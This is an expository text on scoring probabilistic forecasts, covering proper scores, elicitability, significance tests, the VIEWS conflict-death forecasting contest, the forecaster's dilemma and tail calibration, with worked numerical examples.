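Two normal forecasts for the town behind the 7.5 m wall have the same mean of 6.0 m, but the narrow one has a standard deviation of 0.5 m and the wide one 1.0 m. The table gives their scores for a crest of 8.0 m, which floods the town, and for an ordinary crest of 6.5 m.

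| Score | 8.0 m, narrow | 8.0 m, wide | 6.5 m, narrow | 6.5 m, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval score, 90% | 25.2 | 10.4 | 1.64 | 3.29 |
| CRPS | 1.72 | 1.45 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Logarithmic score | 8.23 | 2.92 | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| Brier score for passing the wall | 0.997 | 0.871 | 0.000 | 0.004 |

The wide forecast gets the better score after the flood and the narrow one after the ordinary crest, whichever score is used, but the margins differ greatly. A crest of 8.0 m is four standard deviations from the mean for the narrow forecast and two for the wide one. The logarithmic score of a normal forecast includes half the square of that number, which adds 8 to the narrow forecast's score and 2 to the wide one's. The interval score rises in proportion to the crest's distance beyond the interval, which is 1.18 m for the narrow forecast and 0.36 m for the wide one.

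The CRPS barely separates the two forecasts. Once the crest is far above both, each extra meter adds about a meter to both scores, and the gap between them never exceeds 0.28 m. The Brier score has a related weakness. The narrow forecast gave flooding a 0.1% chance and the wide one 6.7%, so only users with cost-loss ratios between those figures would have acted differently. If all ratios are equally common, that is about one user in fifteen, although the town, with a ratio of 5%, is among them.

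Each score has its own scale, so the size of a gap in the table can still mislead. A fairer comparison is the number of ordinary crests needed to offset the flood's effect on the scores. About nine crests of 6.5 m would make the two forecasts score equally under either the interval score or the CRPS, but it would take 17 under the logarithmic score.

The scores also penalize overconfidence and excessive caution differently. Suppose the crest's true distribution is normal with a mean of 6.0 m and a standard deviation of 1.0 m. The next table shows the average scores of forecasters who report standard deviations of 0.5 m, 1.0 m and 2.0 m.

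| Score | Reports 0.5 m | Reports 1.0 m (correct) | Reports 2.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval score, 90% | 6.27 | 4.13 | 6.58 |
| CRPS | 0.610 | 0.564 | 0.656 |
| Logarithmic score | 2.23 | 1.42 | 1.74 |

The honest report is best in every row, as it must be. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for halving the standard deviation is two and a half times the penalty for doubling it. Under the CRPS it is only half as large, and under the interval score the two penalties are almost equal. A forecaster who is unsure of the right spread and knows the forecasts will be judged by the CRPS therefore risks a smaller penalty with an interval that is too narrow than with one that is too wide.

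This is a reason for users with low cost-loss ratios to look at the logarithmic score as well. For a yes-or-no event, this score corresponds to a population in which a user with a ratio of *r* has weight 1/[*r*(1 − *r*)]. A user with a ratio of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one with a ratio of 50%, whereas the two count equally in the Brier score.

A single outcome that a forecast considered very unlikely can decide a comparison by the logarithmic score, and an outcome given zero probability makes the forecast's score infinitely bad. The score also needs a density, which an ensemble doesn't supply directly, so the result depends on how the evaluator smooths the members into one. The CRPS has neither problem. Evaluators can also restrict it to high values with the threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts only the part of the integral above a threshold fixed in advance.

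If one of the competing forecasts is exactly right, it will have the best average under every strictly proper score, given enough data. Real forecasts are all somewhat wrong, so different scores may rank them differently however long the record. Suppose the true standard deviation lies between those of the narrow and wide forecasts. If it is below 0.68 m, the narrow forecast does better on average under all three scores, and if it is above 0.73 m, the wide one does. As the true value increases from 0.68 m to 0.73 m, the ranking changes first under the logarithmic score and last under the CRPS.

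The choice of score also matters when developers train a model to minimize it. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) retrained TabPFN and TabICL, two AI models that forecast distributions from tables of data, using a range of proper scores. The training score changed how well the models did on other scores, and training on a score didn't always produce the best result on it. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, their paper, suggests choosing the evaluation score to fit the decision and treating the training score as a setting to tune.

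### Which summaries anyone can score

A forecaster may report only a summary of a distribution, such as its mean. To score that report fairly, an evaluator needs a penalty that is lowest on average when the forecaster reports the summary's true value. Statisticians call a summary elicitable if such a penalty exists. The mean is elicitable because squared error is such a penalty, and any quantile is elicitable because the quantile score is one.

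Expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a quantile, is not elicitable by itself, meaning that no score makes the true value the best report for every distribution. A mild version of expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst half of cases. This is $5 million both for a bank that is certain to lose $5 million and for a bank that has a 25% chance of losing $10 million and otherwise loses nothing. If a fair coin toss decides which bank to hold, the average loss in the worst half of cases is $6.25 million. But a score that made $5 million the best report for each bank would also make it the best report for the coin toss, because the expected score for the toss is the average of the expected scores for the two banks. Variance is not elicitable by itself for the same reason.

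In 2016 Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed that expected shortfall becomes elicitable when the forecaster reports value-at-risk along with it. Value-at-risk is the quantile that marks where the tail begins, so the evaluator can use it to score the forecast of the average beyond that point. A regulator comparing two banks' models for expected shortfall should therefore collect both numbers.

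A forecaster might also want to report the shortest interval that contains 90% of the probability. For a lopsided distribution, this is shorter than the central interval, which leaves 5% on each side. But Brehmer and Gneiting prove that no score can elicit it in general. In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, distribution A spreads 90% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1, and distribution B spreads 90% evenly between 0 and 2. Both spread the remaining 10% between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1 for A, but 0 to 2 for B and for every mixture of the two, however little of B it contains.

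A valid score would have to favor "0 to 1" under A and "0 to 2" under B. As the mixture moves gradually from A to B, the difference between the two expected scores also changes gradually, so it must be zero at some mixture in between. There, both reports have the same expected score, although only one is correct. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a valid score exists for narrower families, such as mixtures of normal distributions. In the meantime, anyone running a contest should ask for central intervals.

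If every forecaster must report an interval 2 m long, the evaluator can fairly score them by counting how many outcomes their intervals contain, because nobody can choose the width. The best report is then the 2 m interval most likely to contain the outcome.

Whole-number outcomes can also have more than one valid central interval at the same level. Suppose a count is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The intervals 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 are all valid central 80% intervals, and their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%. All four have the same expected interval score, so a forecaster who knows these probabilities could report any of them and look miscalibrated in a simple check of coverage.

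### Skill scores and tests of equal performance

A CRPS of 0.3 m means little without something to compare it with. A skill score measures the improvement over a reference forecast, such as the historical distribution:

skill = 1 − (average score of the forecast) / (average score of the reference)

If a perfect forecast scores 0, its skill is 1, and a forecast that scores the same as the reference has a skill of 0. In Gneiting and colleagues' simulation, with the climatological forecaster as the reference, the ideal forecaster has a CRPS skill of 29% and the unfocused forecaster 21%. The logarithmic score can be negative and has no natural zero for continuous outcomes, so evaluators usually report differences in it instead of ratios.

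Dividing a forecast's score by the reference's score in each case and then averaging the ratios gives most weight to the outcomes that the reference predicted well. Forecasters could then score better by shifting their forecasts toward the reference, even if the original score was proper. Averaging each set of scores before dividing largely avoids this.

A better average may still be luck. In 1995 the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the usual test. For each of *n* occasions, the evaluator subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's. If *d* is the average difference and *V* is the variance of the differences, the test statistic is

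*d* / √(*V*/*n*)

A test statistic beyond ±1.96 is evidence at the 5% level that the two forecasters differ in expected score. When forecasts overlap or errors persist, *V* must also include the covariances between nearby occasions, because otherwise the test counts one long storm as many separate pieces of evidence.

If the wide forecast for the flood wall is exactly right every year, the test would need roughly 60 years of yearly crests to have an 80% chance of detecting that it is better than the narrow one. The number is about the same for the interval score, the CRPS and the logarithmic score, despite the very different gaps in the table, because a score that produces larger penalties also produces noisier differences.

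### The VIEWS contest on conflict deaths

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent contest that used three scores to evaluate forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. VIEWS, a research project that issues early warnings of political violence, asked teams to forecast the number of deaths in conflicts involving a government for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. Teams could forecast for countries worldwide, for grid cells about 55 km across in Africa and the Middle East, or for both. Thirteen teams submitted 24 models. They also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, as if they did not yet know the outcomes.

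The organizers asked for distributions because very different risks can have the same mean. For example, a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both have a mean of 1.2. The data are also highly skewed, with no deaths in 87% of country-months and 99% of grid-cell months. Each forecast consisted of up to 1,000 draws from the predictive distribution. The main score was the CRPS, and the secondary scores were a 90% interval score and a modified logarithmic score.

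One of the organizers' examples shows why they modified the logarithmic score. Forecaster A gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101. Forecaster B gives equal chances to 0 and 120. If 101 people die, B has a better CRPS than A, 30 compared with 81.8, because B gave a 50% chance to a number close to 101. But B gave no probability to exactly 101, so B's ordinary logarithmic score is infinite. The organizers therefore sorted death counts into 11 bins, from zero to more than 1,000, and added one artificial draw to each bin of every forecast. With base-2 logarithms, this capped the penalty at about 10.

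The artificial draws give forecasters a reason to misreport. Someone who believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of more than 1,000 deaths should submit no draws in that bin, because the organizers will add one anyway, and use that draw for a more likely outcome. In their 2024 preprint, also titled *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues concede that the modified score isn't proper and that a forecaster could gain by shifting draws toward the most likely bin. They doubt that any contestant considered this, which seems reasonable given that the CRPS was the main score. But the distortion affects forecasts of rare, very deadly outcomes, which is where a warning system most needs honest forecasts.

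The interval score has a different weakness, because a 90% interval runs from 0 to 0 whenever less than 5% of the probability is above zero, as it is in most grid cells. The organizers considered a wider interval, but their simulations showed that 1,000 draws are too few to estimate more extreme quantiles reliably for such data.

#### Whether the ranking depended on the score

The organizers scored four simple benchmarks for countries over the six test years, and the order depended on the score.

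| Benchmark forecast | CRPS | Modified logarithmic score | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country's own past 12 months | 49.4 | 0.65 | 874 |
| Past 20 years, all countries together | 56.2 | 1.14 | 1,101 |
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 1.59 | 1,137 |
| Latest month continues | 158.2 | 1.14 | 3,137 |

The benchmark that repeats the latest month is far behind on the CRPS and the interval score but level with the second-best on the logarithmic score. Most of the difference comes from 2023, when it carried the deaths of October 2022 forward into every month. Its CRPS that year was 679, compared with 54 for forecasting no deaths at all. The modified logarithmic score limits the penalty for any single miss, so the benchmark's usually sensible forecasts outweighed a few very large errors.

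The benchmark based on each country's own past 12 months had the best overall result on all three scores, but it did not win every year. In 2022, the benchmark that gave every country the same distribution had the best CRPS. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the live contest, reported in February 2025 that the past-12-months benchmark led that contest for both countries and grid cells, ahead of every contestant.

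Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, report that their models, which combine many decision trees, ranked first among all contributions for grid cells in the live contest. In the test years, the models beat the benchmarks on nearly every score. An exception was 2021, when one model had the best CRPS but the past-12-months benchmark had the best interval score.

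Details of the calculation can change the result. Mittermaier and colleagues give the past-12-months benchmark a logarithmic score of about 0.86 for grid cells, while the organizers give it 0.08 to 0.10. The 11 artificial draws added to the forecast probably explain the gap. The organizers expanded the benchmark's 12 draws to 1,000 before adding them. If an evaluator adds them to the original 12 instead, a forecast of certain peace has only 13 of its 23 draws on zero, and it scores 0.82 even when nobody dies. The decision-tree models' scores of 0.07 to 0.09 are a modest improvement on the organizers' figures for the benchmark, but look about ten times better than the figure from Mittermaier and colleagues.

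#### A few wars dominate the average

An average score in units of deaths depends mostly on the places with the most deaths. In the country forecasts, Ethiopia and Ukraine accounted for nine of the ten largest CRPS values. For the main decision-tree model, the correlation between a year's average CRPS and its total deaths was 0.99998. The average therefore mostly reflects how violent the year was, and we can learn almost nothing about whether forecasters improved by comparing scores between years.

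Skill scores don't fully solve this. In 2018, a forecast of no deaths in any grid cell had a CRPS of 0.144 and the main decision-tree model had one of 0.130, a skill of 10%. In 2022 the scores were 1.138 and 1.127, a skill of 0.9%. The model's advantage fell by about a third, from 0.014 to 0.010, while its skill fell by nine-tenths. The deadliest cells added almost the same large amount to both scores in 2022, which inflated the denominator of the skill score but did little to show which forecaster was better. The difference in CRPS, which the Diebold-Mariano test uses, is more informative here.

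Evaluators can reduce the influence of the largest cases by rescaling. The M4 contest, which covered many unrelated series, divided each interval score by a measure of the series' usual variation. An earlier VIEWS contest scored forecasts of the logarithm of deaths plus one. The organizers abandoned that because adding one is arbitrary and matters a lot when most values are zero. Any rescaling also changes what counts as a good forecast. On a logarithmic scale, confusing 10 deaths with 100 is about as bad as confusing 1,000 with 10,000, which may suit a researcher but not an agency deciding where to send most of its aid.

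Mittermaier and colleagues simulated forecasts with deliberate errors to judge whether a CRPS advantage of 0.007 over the best benchmark is large. Moving 10% of the correct warnings of violence to peaceful cells, and forecasting peace in their place, raised the CRPS by 0.018 to 0.027. The advantage is therefore equivalent to about 3 or 4 correct warnings in every 100. The simulation measures only the size of the advantage, so it cannot show whether the advantage is a real improvement, as they conclude, or random variation. That depends on how much the difference in scores varies from one war to the next, which has to be assessed with a test that treats neighboring cells and months as related.

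They also ranked the forecasts within each country, so that a small conflict counted as much as a large one. Their main model came fifth of six on the CRPS, behind the forecast of no deaths anywhere. In 32 of the 80 countries nobody died in any test year, and the model scored slightly worse in each because it assigned violence a small probability. When they kept only the countries and years with deaths, the model came first on all three scores. That result is encouraging, but the comparison selects cases by their outcomes, which Lerch and colleagues warn against.

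## Judging forecasts on extremes without rewarding false alarms

The decision-tree model in the VIEWS contest moved from fifth place to first when its developers dropped the cases in which nobody died. The public often judges forecasters the same way, by checking after a disaster who predicted it. Lerch and colleagues note that economists who had predicted the 2007–08 financial crisis gained a reputation for superior foresight. They also cite the 2012 case in which an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for not warning the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

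### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch and colleagues use a simulation of 10,000 outcomes to show what goes wrong. Each outcome has a predictable part, μ, which varies from case to case with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part with variance 2/3. Together, the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. The perfect forecaster knows μ and reports the correct distribution around it. The unconditional forecaster reports the standard normal every time. The extremist knows μ but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

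| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, largest 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist forecaster scores by far the worst over all cases but the best on the largest 5% of outcomes. Scoring whole distributions with the CRPS or the logarithmic score doesn't prevent this.

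An outcome usually reaches the top 5% because μ was fairly high and the unpredictable part was high too. With these variances, μ accounts for only a third of an extreme outcome on average. The top 5% of outcomes average about 2.1, and the perfect forecasts for them average about 0.7, which is 1.4 too low. The extremist's forecasts for the same cases average 3.2, which is only 1.1 too high. The perfect forecaster made no mistake, since nobody could have known the unpredictable part in advance. The perfect forecaster's shortfall averages 1.3 for outcomes of 2 and 2.0 for outcomes of 3, so a forecaster who reports the correct mean will seem to do worse the more extreme the selected cases are.

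Selecting cases by the forecast doesn't have this effect. If an evaluator selects all the cases where the perfect forecaster predicted 1, the outcomes average 1. The extremist predicted 3.5 in those same cases, so the comparison shows the full bias of 2.5. An evaluator can therefore fairly judge a forecaster by what happened on the days when they predicted extreme heat, but looking only at the forecasts for days that turned out extremely hot is misleading.

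Lerch and colleagues find that when outcomes are highly predictable, the extremist loses even on the extreme cases. Under squared error, a bias of 2.5 beats an unbiased forecast on the top 5% of outcomes only if the unpredictable part makes up more than about 61% of the variance. A small enough bias would win on those cases unless outcomes were perfectly predictable. The best bias for them is 2.06 times the unpredictable share of the variance, or about 1.4 in this simulation.

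Selecting on the outcome multiplies a score by a weight that depends on the outcome, here 1 for extreme cases and 0 for the rest. This makes a proper score improper, because the forecaster's best report is then the true density multiplied by the weight and rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the crest at the town with the 7.5 m wall truly has a mean of 6.0 m and a standard deviation of 1.0 m. A forecaster judged only after floods scores best by reporting the distribution of crests above 7.5 m every year. This forecast says that a flood is certain and gives a median crest of 7.8 m, and about 14 of every 15 warnings would be false. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster who reports honestly will look bad after a disaster.

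### Fixing the threshold and keeping every case

The remedy is to choose a threshold before seeing the outcomes and then score every case, but count only the part of each forecast that lies above the threshold. For a threshold *t*, the threshold-weighted CRPS is

twCRPS = ∫ [*F*(*x*) − 1(*y* ≤ *x*)]² d*x*, with the integral running from *t* to infinity

The ordinary CRPS adds up Brier scores over all levels, and this version adds them up only over levels above *t*. It is still proper, because each of those Brier scores is proper and the choice of levels doesn't depend on the outcome.

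An evaluator can get the same number by replacing every value below *t* with *t*, in both the forecast and the outcome, and computing the ordinary CRPS. This clipping moves all the forecast probability below *t* onto *t*. The clipped forecast and outcome then agree exactly below *t*, so that range adds nothing to the score, and both are unchanged above *t*.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Beyond the record* with a place where the record temperature is 40 °C. The forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, which gives an 84% chance of a new record.

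- **If the temperature reaches 43 °C**, the score adds up the squared probability of staying below each level from 40 to 43 °C, which comes to about 1.45. The squared probabilities of passing each level above 43 °C add only 0.0001. The ordinary CRPS is almost the same, because the forecast gave little probability to temperatures below 40 °C.
- **If the temperature reaches only 38 °C**, the score adds up the squared probability of passing each level above 40 °C, which comes to 0.60. It would be 0.60 for any other outcome up to 40 °C as well. The ordinary CRPS is 2.44, because it also counts the error between 38 and 40 °C.

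The 0.60 penalty is for a false alarm. Comparing the forecast with a milder one that has a mean of 38 °C and the same standard deviation shows how the penalty works.

| Forecast | Chance of a record | twCRPS if 43 °C | twCRPS if 38 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 41 °C | 84% | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Mean 38 °C | 2% | 2.98 | 0.0001 |

If the outcome is always either 43 or 38 °C, the hotter forecast has the better average score only when 43 °C occurs more than about 28% of the time. An evaluator who scored only the record days would prefer the hotter forecast no matter how rare those days were.

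In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the threshold-weighted CRPS restores the correct ranking of the forecasters. With the threshold at the 95% quantile, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The first two are close because most cases never come near the threshold and add little to either score.

The evaluator still has to choose *t*. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) recommend leaving the choice to forecast users in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*. The threshold can differ between places and seasons if it is set from earlier data. The score gives the same value to two forecasts that differ only below the threshold, so an evaluator should either report the ordinary CRPS too or use a weight that rises gradually.

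Weighting may not make it easier to detect which forecaster is better. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct normal forecast with a Student's t distribution that had the same variance but heavier tails. They chose the number of observations so that about five would fall in the tail of interest. The ordinary logarithmic score, which gives the tail no extra weight, detected the better forecast about as reliably as the weighted scores did. A theorem by Neyman and Pearson explains why. When one of two fully specified distributions is true, no test separates them better than one based on the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data, and the difference in logarithmic scores is the logarithm of that ratio. But the theorem assumes that one of the two forecasts is right. When both are wrong, one may be better overall and the other better for floods above the wall, so a town that cares only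 about floods has good reason to use a weighted score.

### Other ways to weight a score

An evaluator can also discard the part of a forecast below the threshold and rescale the rest, instead of clipping the forecast at the threshold. Allen, Bhend and colleagues compare the two methods in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate probabilistic forecasts*. The score that uses rescaling, the outcome-weighted CRPS, is zero whenever the outcome stays below the threshold. When the outcome exceeds it, only the shape of the forecast above the threshold affects the score. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance of a record and one who gives 84% therefore get the same score if their distributions above 40 °C have the same shape.

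Adding a Brier score for exceeding the threshold corrects part of this. But when no record occurs, a forecaster who put 10% of the probability just above 40 °C gets the same combined score as one who put 10% near 50 °C. The threshold-weighted CRPS penalizes the second forecaster more heavily. It also changes smoothly as the outcome crosses the threshold, whereas a tiny difference in the thermometer reading there can change the outcome-weighted score a lot.

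The logarithmic score has a similar variant, the censored likelihood score. It equals −ln *F*(*t*) if the outcome is at or below the threshold and −ln *f*(*y*) if it is above. When the outcome is 38 °C, the hotter forecast scores 1.84 and the milder one 0.02. When it is 43 °C, they score 2.92 and 13.42. The hotter forecast therefore has the better average score if 43 °C occurs more than about 15% of the time, compared with 28% under the threshold-weighted CRPS. As with the unweighted versions, the logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster more heavily than the CRPS does for nearly ruling out what happened.

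Comparisons across many places raise the problem that a few wars caused in the VIEWS contest. If rainfall extremes vary ten times as much in one region as in another, the same percentage error in the spread adds ten times as much to the CRPS. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues argue that this is often undesirable, because each region has built its drains and dams for its own climate and needs forecasts that are accurate on that scale. They propose a scaled version of the weighted CRPS. With *X* and *X*′ as independent draws from the forecast, and with all values clipped at the threshold, it is

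swCRPS = E|*X* − *y*| / E|*X* − *X*′| + ½ ln E|*X* − *X*′|

The first term measures the error relative to the forecast's own spread, and the second stops forecasters from lowering the first by inflating the spread. The score is insensitive to scale only above the threshold, because the chance of exceeding it still depends on the scale. The censored likelihood score has the same property. For ensembles, the scaled score is undefined if no member exceeds the threshold, because the clipped spread is then zero.

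### Why an average score can't identify the tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that for every proper score with finite averages, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. This limit applies to all of the scores above, because they are averages over cases, and no choice of weights removes it.

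For the proof, let *G* be the true distribution and *H* one with a heavier tail. Let the forecast *M* mix them, with weight 1 − λ on *G* and λ on *H*. Let *S*(*A*, *B*) be the expected score of forecast *A* when outcomes follow *B*.

1. If outcomes followed *M*, then *M* would be the best report, so *S*(*M*, *M*) ≤ *S*(*G*, *M*).
2. An outcome from *M* comes from *G* with probability 1 − λ and from *H* with probability λ. Both sides therefore split into two parts: (1 − λ)*S*(*M*, *G*) + λ*S*(*M*, *H*) ≤ (1 − λ)*S*(*G*, *G*) + λ*S*(*G*, *H*).
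3. *S*(*M*, *H*) can't be lower than *S*(*H*, *H*). Putting *S*(*H*, *H*) in its place and rearranging gives *S*(*M*, *G*) − *S*(*G*, *G*) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] · [*S*(*G*, *H*) − *S*(*H*, *H*)].

The last bracket is a fixed number, so the penalty for reporting *M* goes to zero as λ does. But however small λ is, *M* has the tail of *H* far enough out, because the tail probability decreases faster under *G* than under *H*.

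Suppose a company's losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1 million. A forecaster instead uses a mixture that gives 99% weight to this true distribution and 1% to a distribution with a tail index of 2. The expected CRPS is $500,000 for the true distribution and about $6 higher for the mixture. Their 99% quantiles are also close, at $4.6 million and $4.7 million. But the 99.99% quantile is $9.2 million for the true distribution and $18 million for the mixture, and the mixture overstates the probability of a loss above $20 million by a factor of about 40,000.

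Brehmer and Strokorb also prove that the tail index is not elicitable. Expected shortfall becomes elicitable when reported together with value-at-risk, but under mild conditions no finite set of additional quantities makes the tail index elicitable.

Using many scores at once doesn't help much. Allen and colleagues, in their paper on tail calibration, consider any collection of proper scores, even an infinite one. Suppose that for every forecast with too heavy a tail, at least one score in the collection imposes a penalty above some fixed minimum. These forecasts include the mixtures with a tiny λ. By the inequality in step 3, a score can penalize such a mixture by the minimum only if *S*(*G*, *H*) − *S*(*H*, *H*) is very large, and the required difference grows without limit as λ shrinks. Across the collection, the penalties for reporting *G* when the truth is *H* would therefore be unlimited.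 The collection could be used to distinguish a right tail from a wrong one, but not to rank two forecasters whose tails are both wrong, which is the usual situation.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues think people have drawn too strong a conclusion from these results. The same problem affects the variance, since a mixture with a tiny λ can have any variance and still score almost perfectly, yet people continue to score ordinary forecasts. Scores can evaluate forecasts only over the range of outcomes that the data cover. Most users also want to predict next year's highest water level, or how far it will exceed a certain mark, rather than the tail index itself, and average scores work for those predictions as they do for any other forecast. Brehmer and Strokorb largely agree, and say that evaluators can still score high quantiles and expected shortfall.

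Each side is right for some users of the company's loss forecasts. An average score is adequate for a user who needs the 99% quantile, because the mixture is nearly correct there, but useless for one who needs the 99.99% quantile. Counting the largest losses would work a little better, but it requires a lot of data. Even among 10,000 losses, the expected number above $9.2 million is one under the true distribution and about four under the mixture.

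#### Looking at the largest scores

Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, conclude that evaluators should stop relying on averages for extremes. They point out how much depends on the tail. For example, if two heavy-tailed distributions both have a median of 1, the one with a tail index of 1 exceeds 99 one time in a hundred, while the one with an index of 0.91 exceeds 138 just as often.

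They also give an example in which they think the CRPS ranks forecasters wrongly. Each outcome is exponential, with a mean that varies from case to case. The ideal forecaster knows the mean. The climatological forecaster always reports the overall distribution of outcomes, which has a heavy tail. An extremist reports an exponential distribution with 1.8 times the true mean. The climatological forecaster's average CRPS is 14% higher than the ideal forecaster's and the extremist's is 23% higher, although the extremist, unlike the climatological forecaster, has the right type of tail.

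This example is less convincing than the theorem. The extremist's tail has the right type, but when the true chance of passing a level is 1 in 1,000, the extremist puts it at 1 in 46. The CRPS penalizes these forecasts, as it should, because a user with a low cost-loss ratio would waste a lot of money acting on them.

Taillardat and colleagues propose examining the distribution of the scores, especially the largest. When an outcome is far above the forecast, the CRPS rises about one for one with the outcome. A climatological forecaster's largest scores therefore have the same kind of tail as the outcomes, while a better-informed forecaster's scores differ from it. Their index measures this difference and is 0 for the climatological forecaster, approaching 1 as the difference grows.

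In a simulation with a million outcomes, the index ranked the calibrated forecasters in the right order at every threshold. But the extremists got higher values than the ideal forecaster, so an evaluator who skipped the calibration check would be rewarding false alarms again. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues find the idea useful but don't see how to turn it into a general rule for ranking forecasts.

### Tail calibration

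Allen and colleagues instead test calibration directly in the tail, where ordinary tests can miss problems. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a forecaster alternates at random between predicting an even spread from −1 to 1 and one from 0 to 2. The PIT histogram is flat, but the two forecasts put the chance of exceeding 0.9 at 5% and 55%, an average of 30%, when the true chance is 10%.

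An outcome passes a level well above a threshold *t* only if it passes *t* and then goes some distance further. Tail calibration covers each part separately.

**Occurrence.** The evaluator divides the number of outcomes above *t* by the sum of the forecast probabilities of passing *t*. If 1,000 forecasts each gave a 2% chance, they implied 20 exceedances, and 30 actual ones would make the ratio 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts made extremes look too rare, and a ratio below 1 means that they made them look too common. (Van Velthoven and colleagues divide the other way round, so their ratio has the opposite meaning.)

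**Severity.** For each outcome above *t*, the evaluator computes the excess PIT:

*z* = [*F*(*y*) − *F*(*t*)] / [1 − *F*(*t*)]

This is the probability the forecast gave to an excess no larger than the actual one, given that the outcome passed the threshold. For the forecast with a mean of 41 °C, an outcome of 43 °C has an excess PIT of 0.97, so the forecast expected only 3% of new records to be that hot or hotter. If the forecasts get the size of the excesses right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values that pile up near 1 mean that the extremes were worse than forecast.

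A forecast is tail calibrated if, as the threshold rises toward the highest possible outcome, the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the distribution of the excess PIT values approaches uniform.

Neither condition is enough on its own. Suppose a forecaster always gives ten times the true chance of exceeding the threshold but has the right distribution shape beyond it. That forecaster passes the severity test but raises ten times too many alarms. Allen and colleagues illustrate the reverse failure, which is harder to see, with a "misinformed forecaster" who knows how widely conditions vary but has the wrong information about each day.

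In a simplified version, half of all days are stormy, with exponentially distributed rainfall averaging 20 mm, and half are calm, with an average of 5 mm. The forecaster tosses a coin to decide which distribution to report. Averaged over all days, the forecast chance of exceeding 60 mm is exactly right, at 2.5%, so the occurrence ratio is 1. But nearly all the days above 60 mm are stormy, and on half of them the forecaster has reported the calm distribution. On those days, the forecast chance that rainfall will exceed 80 mm once it has passed 60 mm is 2%, while the true chance is 37%. In the version by Allen and colleagues, conditions vary continuously, and the problem gets worse as the threshold rises, until almost every excess PIT is close to 1.

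#### The diagnostic plot

Allen and colleagues combine the two conditions in one curve. For each value *u* between 0 and 1, they count the outcomes above the threshold *t* whose excess PIT is at most *u*, then divide that count by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding *t*. If the forecast is tail-calibrated and the threshold is high, the curve lies close to the diagonal. Its height at *u* = 1 is the occurrence ratio. If the threshold is so low that every outcome exceeds it, the curve is the ordinary PIT check.

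A curve below the diagonal can mean that the forecast chance of passing the threshold was too high, or that the excesses were larger than forecast. To tell which, the evaluator plots the occurrence ratio and the excess PIT values separately, and repeats all three plots at several thresholds.

The climatological forecaster also passes these tests until the evaluator splits the cases by something known in advance. Allen and colleagues suggest using such splits to compare forecasters. Under their approach, the better forecast for extremes is the one that stays tail calibrated when the evaluator splits the cases by more information. This comparison often gives no ranking, for example when both forecasts fail.

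### Rain in central Europe

Allen and colleagues applied the method to one-day forecasts of rain and snow at 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, a total of 81,548 forecasts. They used thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, which are roughly the 97%, 99% and 99.5% quantiles, and compared four kinds of forecast:

- ECMWF's ensemble of 51 members, which gives no probability to anything above its highest member.
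- A smoothed version, which replaces the members with a logistic distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation.
- A logistic distribution with a center and spread corrected using 20 years of past forecasts.
- A generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which can have a heavier tail, corrected in the same way.

The raw ensemble was underdispersed and predicted too much rain overall. Its tail was badly miscalibrated, and more so at higher thresholds. Smoothing improved the tail but seemed to make overall calibration worse. Both corrected forecasts were much better calibrated overall. The logistic forecast's tail was much too light, so it understated the heaviest rain, while the curves for the GEV forecast stayed close to the diagonal. But the logistic forecast's average CRPS was about 1% better, so an evaluator using the usual tools would have chosen it.

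This is good evidence that the average CRPS can favor the wrong forecast for extremes, since the fault in the logistic tail was large. The evidence that the GEV forecast is tail calibrated is weaker. Its test results at 10 and 15 mm were mixed, while the other three forecasts failed both tests with p-values of practically zero.

| Threshold | Approximate number of exceedances | p-value for occurrence | p-value for severity |
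|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 2,400 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 800 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 400 | 0.04 | 0.83 |

The severity test rejects the GEV forecast at 5 and 10 mm but not at 15 mm. The forecast may become accurate in the far tail, which is all that tail calibration requires, or the test may have too little data there. With 2,400 exceedances, the test can detect a departure of about 3 percentage points from an even spread, but with 400 the departure must be about 7 points.

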